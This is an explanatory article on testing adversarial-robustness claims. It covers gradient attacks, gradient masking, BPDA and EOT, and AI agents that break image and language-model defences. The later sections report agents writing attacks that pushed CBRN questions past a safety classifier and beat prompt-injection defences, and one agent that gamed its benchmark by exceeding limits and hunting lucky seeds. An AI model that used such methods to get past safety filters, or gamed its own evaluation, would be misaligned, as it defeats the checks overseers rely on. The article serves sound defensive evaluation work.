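# Testing claims of adversarial robustness: attack-budget curves, ablation studies and other checks on a defence evaluation

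## What a robustness claim says and why a failed attack is weak evidence for it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers try to increase it with defences, which may change the model, its training or the way it handles inputs. They usually judge a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. They developed most of the methods for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

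An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, also used in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017), starts with a photograph of a panda. After a small, calculated change to the pixels, the picture still shows a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated the effect on an image network called GoogLeNet by changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

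Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such a small change is enough. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The change to the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

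### Threat models and distances

A claim of robustness means little until it specifies an attacker. This specification is called the threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, as when someone hiding malware wants it labelled harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole model and defence, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. Carlini and colleagues follow the old rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works.

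A robustness claim should state the attacker's capabilities as a number. For images, the convention is to cap the distance between the original and the altered picture at a perturbation budget, ε. If an image is written as a list of values between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two distances permit different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 at once by about 3% of their range, which comes to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out that attack but allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, which is half its range.

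Those two budgets are the usual ones for CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, adopted them from earlier work, along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The field settled on such values because changes that small should not alter what the picture shows. Researchers don't expect real attackers to keep to them. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails against changes this small will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Withstanding the small changes does not show that a model would withstand realistic ones.

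An example of a complete claim is that a model has 50% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images against an attacker who knows everything about the model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only bound it

The 50% in such a claim is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For a classifier f and test pairs of an input x and its true label y:

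robust accuracy at ε = share of pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε

A robustness claim is hard to test because it covers every allowed perturbation of an image. A few thousand test images give a good estimate of ordinary accuracy, which is an average, but robust accuracy depends on the worst point in a 3,072-dimensional region around each image, and random sampling is a poor way to find that point. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Computing robust accuracy exactly is also impractical. Croce and colleagues note that for these distances the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

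Evaluators therefore run an attack, a search for some δ that works, and count the images on which the search comes back empty. The two possible outcomes for an image do not carry equal weight. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the matter is closed, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong label. If it finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the search missed it. Every miss adds an image to the surviving pile that does not belong there. The measured figure can only be equal to the true robust accuracy or higher, so it is an upper bound. (Proofs of robustness, where they exist, give a lower bound.)

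*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as its average loss (a number measuring how wrong its outputs are) under the worst allowed perturbations, minus its average loss under the attack actually used. Unlike the sampling error in an ordinary test score, which can go in either direction and shrinks with more data, this gap can only make the defence look better than it is. A larger test set doesn't reduce it, because it comes from the attack's failure to find the worst perturbations. The gap can account for most of a reported result. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images with a generative model before classifying them, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original style of evaluation, but less than 10% under the stronger attack that Uesato and colleagues ran.

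Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, checked how common such gaps were. They combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it, without tuning, on 49 models from published defence papers. It produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The measured robustness of one model depended heavily on the choice of attack. The model classified 93.52% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy was 89.48% under one gradient-based attack in the package but 0.00% under a similar attack that differed mainly in the quantity being maximised.

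### Attack success rate

Many papers report the attacker's side of the ledger instead. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, and for classifiers the sensible count covers only inputs that the model got right beforehand, since there is no credit in fooling a model that is already wrong. Take N test images, of which the model classifies M correctly, and let the attack flip K of those. Clean accuracy is M/N, attack success rate is K/M, and robust accuracy is (M − K)/N. It follows that

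robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Croce and Hein report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, one trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the 10,000 test images, the model classified 8,714 correctly before the attack and 4,404 after it, so the attack flipped 4,310. The attack success rate is therefore 4,310/8,714, or 49.5%, and 0.8714 × (1 − 0.495) gives the 44% accuracy under attack.

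Dividing the same 4,310 successes by all 10,000 images gives 43.1%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 56.0%, because this also counts the 1,286 images the model misclassified before the attack. All three figures describe one experiment, and any of them may be called the "attack success rate", so comparing two published rates requires knowing their denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) both count only initially correct inputs, and *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that the subtraction works only for a model with 100% clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues add that some papers count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong. Other papers drop the fixed budget and report the median size of perturbation needed, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists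 among the reasons that published attack results are so hard to compare.

### The standard attack

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss. In training, the gradient is computed with respect to the model's weights and used to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

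The simplest use of it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the GoogLeNet example. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

That is the right move if the loss is a straight slope all the way to the edge of the budget. If it bends on the way, the attack overshoots or heads somewhere useless. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each one:

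xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value back to within ε of the original, and to the valid range for pixels.
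5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

On the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that began at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up. The pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes in the surrounding pixels then reverse the gradient, the next step brings it down to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 100 to 108 in one step and stopped. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) sets out a more general form of the method. For the ℓ2 distance, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and the projection pulls the point back into a ball around the original.

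Measured robustness depends on how much computation the attack uses. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that scored 87.3% on clean images. At ε = 8/255, the same model's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also found that networks trained only on FGSM examples at a similar budget learned to resist FGSM but showed no robustness to PGD. Carlini and colleagues accordingly warn against ever using FGSM as the only attack, since its inventors designed it to illustrate a point about linearity, not to stress-test defences.

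Mądry and colleagues had reason to think PGD was close to the best possible gradient-based attack. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they observed this only in the networks they examined, some trained normally and some adversarially, and it gives no assurance about a network whose gradients don't help the search.

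### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but following its gradients does not lead to them. A one-dimensional example is enough to show this.

Suppose a model takes a single number x as input and uses x itself as its score. It answers "cat" when the score exceeds 0.5 and "airplane" otherwise. The input is 0.42 and the attack budget is 0.1. The score has a slope of 1 everywhere, so an attacker who follows the slope increases x past 0.5 and gets "cat".

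A defence could add a staircase function that rounds x up to the next tenth before the model scores it. The input 0.42 becomes 0.5, which does not exceed 0.5, so the answer is still "airplane". The input 0.51 becomes 0.6, so the answer is still "cat". The staircase changes no decision at any value of x, and the adversarial example at 0.51 remains. But the slope is now zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where a search will almost never land, even though the value rises at each jump. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the slope, so if it starts at 0.42 it doesn't move, and an evaluator would record a failed attack.

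Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used this staircase function, ceil(cx)/c with c steps per unit, to show that a proposed robustness score based on sampled gradients would be very high for a fragile model. With c = 255, the function only rounds inputs to ordinary 8-bit precision, so it barely affects the model's performance.

Hiding a model's gradient also fails against an attacker who does not need it. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an attacker who trains a smooth imitation of the defended model, finds adversarial examples for the imitation and tries them on the original, where they very often work. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) had already illustrated this with a defended model whose slopes are near zero and a substitute model whose slopes are not.

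Masking doesn't require intent, or even a visible staircase. A classifier's output probabilities depend on raw scores called logits, and multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no decision. It does push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in this condition. A PGD variant using the usual loss left it at 79.67%, hardly below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while AutoAttack as a whole brought it down to 40.22%. (The defence's own authors had reported 43.17%, so they had not fallen for it.)

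### The ICLR 2018 defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that results from how a defence is built. Under each paper's own threat model, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

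Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that changes in steps, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Another defence switched off parts of the network at random, and its authors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws reduced its accuracy to 0%. A third defence, which resized and padded images at random, had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under its authors' strongest attack, counting only images the classifier originally got right. Its accuracy also fell to zero. Defense-GAN, a defence for images of handwritten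 digits, was partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time.

The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. The one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack in this study, and AutoAttack later lowered that by about three points. So an attack sometimes fails because the defence is robust. But the seven masked defences had also come with failed attacks, and peer reviewers had accepted them.

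Defence authors responded by testing more seriously. Tramèr and colleagues report that adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defence being evaluated, went from almost unknown in defence papers in 2017 to nearly universal by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one.

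## Setting up the evaluation as an attempt to break the defence

Most of the researchers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had first tried to break them themselves and failed. They accepted that a defence needs an adaptive test, but made mistakes in carrying it out.

The guiding principle comes from a talk that Athalye and colleagues gave at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with advice drawn from their study of the ICLR defences. They wrote in their slides that the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG", rather than to show that it is right. The evaluator tries to break the defence, and may claim robustness only if a serious effort fails. In a companion talk, Athalye and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary machine-learning practice, where a researcher measures a model's accuracy on a test set. Security has no single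 test set, because an attacker chooses inputs to suit the particular defence.

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a cipher to explain why withstanding existing attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Rot-13 shifts every letter 13 places, so anyone can read the message by shifting the letters back. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails every time, but the cipher is no safer because the attacker can simply shift back by 14 instead. Carlini added that the defences in well over half of the roughly 200 papers then in circulation could already withstand attacks that did not take them into account, so another such result was no advance.

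The following year Carlini and colleagues built the principle into their guidelines, which describe robustness as a negative goal. A designer can demonstrate a positive goal, such as classifying 95% of clean images correctly, by achieving it, but demonstrating robustness requires showing that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors who have built a defence to switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that it is ineffective. This is difficult partly because a bug in the attack code can produce a low success rate, just as a sound defence does, which makes mistakes hard to notice.

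Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, restated the principle for large language models, writing that an empirical evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They were discussing defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as an email). They thought evaluation practice had gone backwards. Many authors tested defences on static sets of old attack prompts, or ran general-purpose attack algorithms without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences.

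### One attack against all attacks

The evaluation is set up as an attempt to break the defence because one working attack is enough to refute a robustness claim. However many attacks fail, one that nobody has thought of yet could still succeed.

A failed attack is some evidence that a defence is robust, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to break a weak defence. An evaluator can therefore make a failure more informative only by improving the attack. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, observed that researchers had proposed several hundred defences and that attacks had soon broken most of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 80% of new defences are weak. If an attack that breaks 10% of weak defences fails against a new one, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the new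 defence is weak drops from 80% to 0.72/0.92, or 78%. If the attack breaks 90% of weak defences, the same failure lowers the chance to 0.08/0.28, or 29%.

The same reasoning explains why Carlini and colleagues see little use in running several nearly identical attacks. If masked gradients make PGD fail, they will also make a close variant fail, so the second failure adds almost no new information about the defence.

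### Before the first attack

The evaluator should define the threat model before running any attacks, because an evaluator who defines it afterwards can always exclude the attacks that worked. Athalye and colleagues suggest writing down the dataset, the definition of an adversarial example and what the attacker knows about the architecture, parameters, training data and randomness. A black-box threat model should also say whether the attacker may query the model.

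The attacker must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, adversarial examples measured by the ℓ∞ distance may be interesting, but Carlini and colleagues do not count them as a break. However, the threat model should not prescribe the attacker's method. They point out, for example, that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000.

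The evaluator should also assume that the attacker has read the paper and the code. A defender may keep some values secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if they are easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to all the network's outputs fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

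The next step is to form hypotheses about how the defence could fail. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then studied the source code, which they found a better guide to the defence's behaviour than its theory. One of the thirteen defences they evaluated was a generative classifier, which scores each possible label by how well a model of that class can reconstruct the image. It combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector for suspicious inputs. They wrote down two hypotheses, each of which led directly to an experiment. The first was that the four terms were probably not equally important, so an attack on one of them might be enough. The second was that an attack that fooled the classifier would probably need only slight changes to fool the detector.

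The experiments also produced a result that neither hypothesis had predicted. Trying a few thousand random perturbations per image pushed accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, below 50%. The perturbations mattered less than the repetition. The classifier's sampling was so noisy that it mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

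Evaluators should record the attacks that fail as well as those that succeed, because a paper's evidence for robustness consists entirely of failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier attack papers usually presented only the final, successful attack, so readers could not learn how its authors had found it or what else they had tried. The 2019 guidelines recommend reporting each attack's settings, and favour a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a huge one full of near-duplicates.

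### Building an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack on a classifier is usually PGD with some of its parts replaced. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when a simple version fails, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail. They also advise attacking the whole defence, including any step that processes the image before classification. An attacker who omits such a step computes gradients for a different system from the one that will classify the image.

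#### Choosing the loss

The attack also needs to maximise the right loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may end at an input that does not break the defence, so more computation cannot fix the problem.

They found this fault in the evaluation of a 2019 defence, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, that tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to them. Let m(x) be the margin of an image, meaning the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of some other class. The defence computes

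score(x) = m(x) − average of m(x + noise)

and rejects the image if the score is too high for any other class. The idea is that noise should barely affect the margin of an ordinary image.

Suppose, for illustration, that noise reduces an ordinary image's margin from 5 to 4.8, giving a score of 0.2. PGD with the usual loss keeps increasing the model's confidence in the wrong label, so it might produce an image with a margin of 30, which noise cuts to 12. The score is then 18, and the defence rejects the image. An attack that looks for the smallest possible perturbation stops just across the class boundary, with a margin of perhaps 0.5. Noise sends the image back across to −3, and the resulting score of 3.5 may also be too high. Both attacks fool the classifier, but neither is designed to keep the score low, and running PGD for longer may only raise it.

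Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a perturbed image x′ whose logits z matched it, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

An image that matches has the confidence of an ordinary image and probably its resistance to noise. The original paper claimed that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the same setting, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected 17% of the altered images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. After Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new loss over random noise, the defence detected none. The original evaluation had averaged over noise too, but with the ordinary loss, and most of its attacks had failed.

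#### Non-differentiable parts: BPDA

Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, that gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this case. The attacker runs the real step when computing the model's output but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient.

Suppose a defence applies a step t to the image and passes the result to a classifier h. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

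∇ₓ L(h(t(x)), y) = Jₜ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(h(u), y), evaluated at u = t(x)

where Jₜ is the table of slopes of t, one for each pair of output and input values. If t rounds its input, those slopes are zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. BPDA picks a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ t(x) and uses its slopes instead:

∇ₓ L(h(t(x)), y) ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(h(u), y), evaluated at u = t(x)

The second factor still uses the true output t(x). Many defences only clean up the image, so t(x) is close to x and the attacker can take g(x) = x. The first factor is then the identity and drops out. The attacker can handle a non-differentiable layer deeper in the network the same way, at its own place in the chain.

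BPDA defeats the staircase defence from the earlier one-dimensional example. In that example, the model answers "cat" only above 0.5, and PGD never moved from 0.42 because the slope was zero. With g(x) = x, the attacker treats the staircase as having a slope of 1. In steps of 0.05, the attack moves to 0.47, which still rounds up to 0.5, and then to 0.52, the edge of the budget. That rounds up to 0.6, and the model answers "cat".

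The substitute has to resemble the original, but sometimes there is a simpler remedy. One of the thirteen defences effectively applied log(exp(v)) to its outputs, which mathematically returns v unchanged but made the gradients unstable when computed. Tramèr and colleagues note that removing this operation was enough to break the defence.

#### Randomness: EOT

A defence that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method for a different purpose, to make adversarial images that went on working when the angle or viewpoint changed. Athalye and colleagues then turned it on randomised defences. If f_r is the classifier with random choice r, the attacker uses

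∇ₓ E_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

where r₁ to rₙ are n independent draws. The attack makes new draws at every step and feeds the average into PGD. In practice the attacker applies the same averaging to the loss.

The number of draws can determine whether the attack succeeds. Suppose that for one pixel the true average slope is 1, but individual draws vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the correct sign only 58% of the time, so PGD moves that pixel almost at random. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is correct 98% of the time. An evaluator who uses too few draws will record a failed attack and may credit the defence for it.

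#### Running to convergence

An attack that stops too early provides little evidence of a defence's robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of iterations. If success rises, the attack had not converged. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations when each step changes a pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and one published white-box attack took a million iterations. They also suggest repeating the attack from at least ten random starting points.

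An attack can pass the doubling test and still be useless. On the staircase, PGD stays at 0.42 however long it runs. Croce and Hein observed a milder version in real networks, where PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few iterations at a lower loss than a better search could reach. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice the size of the budget. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. A curve that is still rising shows that an attack needs more time, but levelling off doesn't rule out a stuck search.

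### From hypothesis to broken defence

Another of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 0.9, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.70, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.71, the layer's output jumps to 0.9, 0, 0.71 and 0. The designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this defence, and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

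Tramèr and colleagues suspected early on that the original attacks might not have converged, because they had run for only 20 to 40 steps with no restarts. They were also suspicious of the choice of attacks. The designers had assumed that attacks using gradients are always stronger than attacks that only query the model, so they left out direct query attacks and relied on transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the model. Transfer attacks often fail when the two networks differ internally, even if they share an architecture.

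Running PGD for 400 steps was inconclusive because the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore plotted the loss along a random direction away from an image. The loss stayed roughly flat, jumped, and went flat again within a 0.1% change to the input, so the gradient at any point described only the small plateau around it.

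This suggested a new hypothesis, that the average slope over a wider region would still point towards adversarial examples. At each step they estimated that average from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation equal to the budget. After 100 steps, and so about two million perturbations per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (The second figure is far below what adversarial training achieves alone.)

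None of this required a new technique, and Tramèr and colleagues say the same of all thirteen attacks. They chose defences that leading conferences had accepted and that illustrated different ideas. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that only three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive attack. The others often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, whether or not it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues sorted their repairs to the evaluations into six themes. The most common, attacking the full defence or something close to it, applied to seven of the thirteen, and using a consistent loss was part of the repair for five.

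### Two objections

Carlini himself raises the objection that the principle asks people to work against their own interests. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result they can't publish. He doesn't accuse anyone of planning a weak evaluation, but strong attacks take time, and researchers have little to spare when nobody demands them. Reviewers can't be relied on to catch weak evaluations either, since each major conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers and there were too few specialists to read them.

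An adaptive test can fall short even when it is done in good faith. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes Tool-Guard, which defends language-model agents against attackers who hide instructions in the descriptions of the tools an agent can use. Its adaptive attacks included injections reworded to get past the defence's checks. These never succeeded against Tool-Guard, but they also succeeded less often than the original injections against the baseline system. The rewording had weakened the attack in general, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence works. The paper also applied two established jailbreaking methods, PAIR and TAP, which improved on the original injections but still very rarely succeeded against Tool-Guard. This is better evidence, but both are general-purpose methods that predate the defence.

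The usual answer to the incentive problem is to have other people attack the defence. Athalye and colleagues called for more papers that re-evaluate existing defences, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was only one for every ten that proposed a defence. They urge authors to release their code and trained models, which saves outsiders time; in the ICLR study, reimplementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Nasr and colleagues still want authors to try to break their own work by hand, because a defence's designer is often best placed to see its weak points. Because none of this removes the incentive, a reader should give a self-evaluation less weight than an attack by outsiders, at least until somebody else has had the code and a reason to use it.

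The other objection is that no real attacker has unlimited time. Under the 2019 guidelines, evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, but an actual spammer or fraudster will give up long before that. Nasr and colleagues answer that they are testing whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a system may require more computation than anyone can perform. But a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer that protection.

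I find the reply convincing for claims of robustness as such, but it leaves room for a more modest claim.

A defender who wants credit for making attacks require more queries or computation can set a limit on either in the threat model, and then show that attackers who stay within the limit fail. Carlini wants conferences to accept more defences with narrow threat models. The limit has to describe a plausible attacker, though, and "runs PGD for 40 steps" does not.

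### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. Standard attack packages and, more recently, AI agents have tested that conclusion.

AutoAttack, the package that Croce and Hein ran on published defences, has four parts: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a white-box attack called FAB that looks for small perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. One version of Auto-PGD uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to cope with very large logits, whose basic form is

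−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. If the logits are 8, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/6. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, whereas the ordinary loss would then have a gradient of zero. Across the ℓ∞ models in their comparison, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with the ordinary loss and 48.53% with the new one.

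The argument for a package like AutoAttack is that it takes the user's judgement out of the test. Croce and Hein found that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. But all four of its attacks search only for an input that gets a wrong label. They are not designed to keep the detection score low in a defence like *The Odds are Odd*, or to find a smooth substitute for a rounding step. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack, which is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues concluded.

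AI agents are a more serious challenge to the 2020 claim, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 51 real implementations of image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They counted a defence as broken if an agent pushed its accuracy below half its accuracy on clean images. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Among individual models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises.

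An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. The agent had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, carry out a single-step FGSM attack and extend that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Of the 40 failures, 29 came before any attack had begun, often because the code was hard to convert. Other failures came from adapting the attack to the defence. In one case, the agent's BPDA substitute for a non-differentiable step had a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels, which was unrelated to the original step. The agent also never found the right fix when PGD failed because a defence masked its gradients. The attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. All these models date from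 2025 or earlier, so the results are a lower bound on what agents can do now.

Agents have since attacked language-model defences as well. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes coding assistants that read the code of three prompt-injection defences, found hidden prompts and assumptions in it, and wrote attacks to exploit them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

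*Claudini* (2026) has agents invent the attack algorithm. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with 33 published methods that search for a short string of text to add to a prompt. It proposes a new method, runs it within a fixed computing budget, looks at the result and tries again. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best agent-written method got 32 past it, compared with 19 for the best existing method. Methods that agents had developed on unrelated models, with random target text, succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing method reached 82% even after automatic tuning.

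The agents got their results mostly by recombining and tuning published ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with just one published method, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library (lower is better). One agent began to game the test once it ran out of real improvements, by lengthening the added text beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. Its training score improved but its results on unseen targets did not, so anyone who uses such an agent needs to hold back some targets for testing. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive this kind of search.

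Taken literally, the 2020 claim no longer holds, since agents now write attacks that break real defences. But how much of the work they automate varies. In *Claudini*, people still chose the goal. For the safety filter, they specified the exact output that the attack should force, which skips the model's reasoning and declares the message safe. Choosing that goal corresponds to choosing the loss, which Tramèr and colleagues regard as the key part of an adaptive attack. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* and *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had to work out more of this from the defence itself. Nasr and colleagues also found in October 2025 that human attackers broke language-model defences in cases where the study's automated search failed.

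An agent's failure to break a defence counts as evidence in the same way as any other attacker's. If 80% of new defences are weak and an agent breaks 37% of the weak ones, its failure to break a new defence lowers the chance that the defence is weak only from 80% to about 72%.

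## Checking that attack success rises with the perturbation budget

An evaluator whose attack has failed usually has no stronger attack to compare it with. Some faults still show up in the attack's own results, because a few facts about robust accuracy hold for every model. The most useful is that a larger perturbation budget never makes a model harder to attack. If an attack succeeds less often when it is allowed to change the image more, it has missed adversarial examples.

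Athalye and colleagues listed failing this check among five signs of masked gradients in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues made the check one of the basic sanity tests in their 2019 guidelines. The evaluator runs the same attack at several budgets and plots a budget curve of either robust accuracy or attack success rate against ε.

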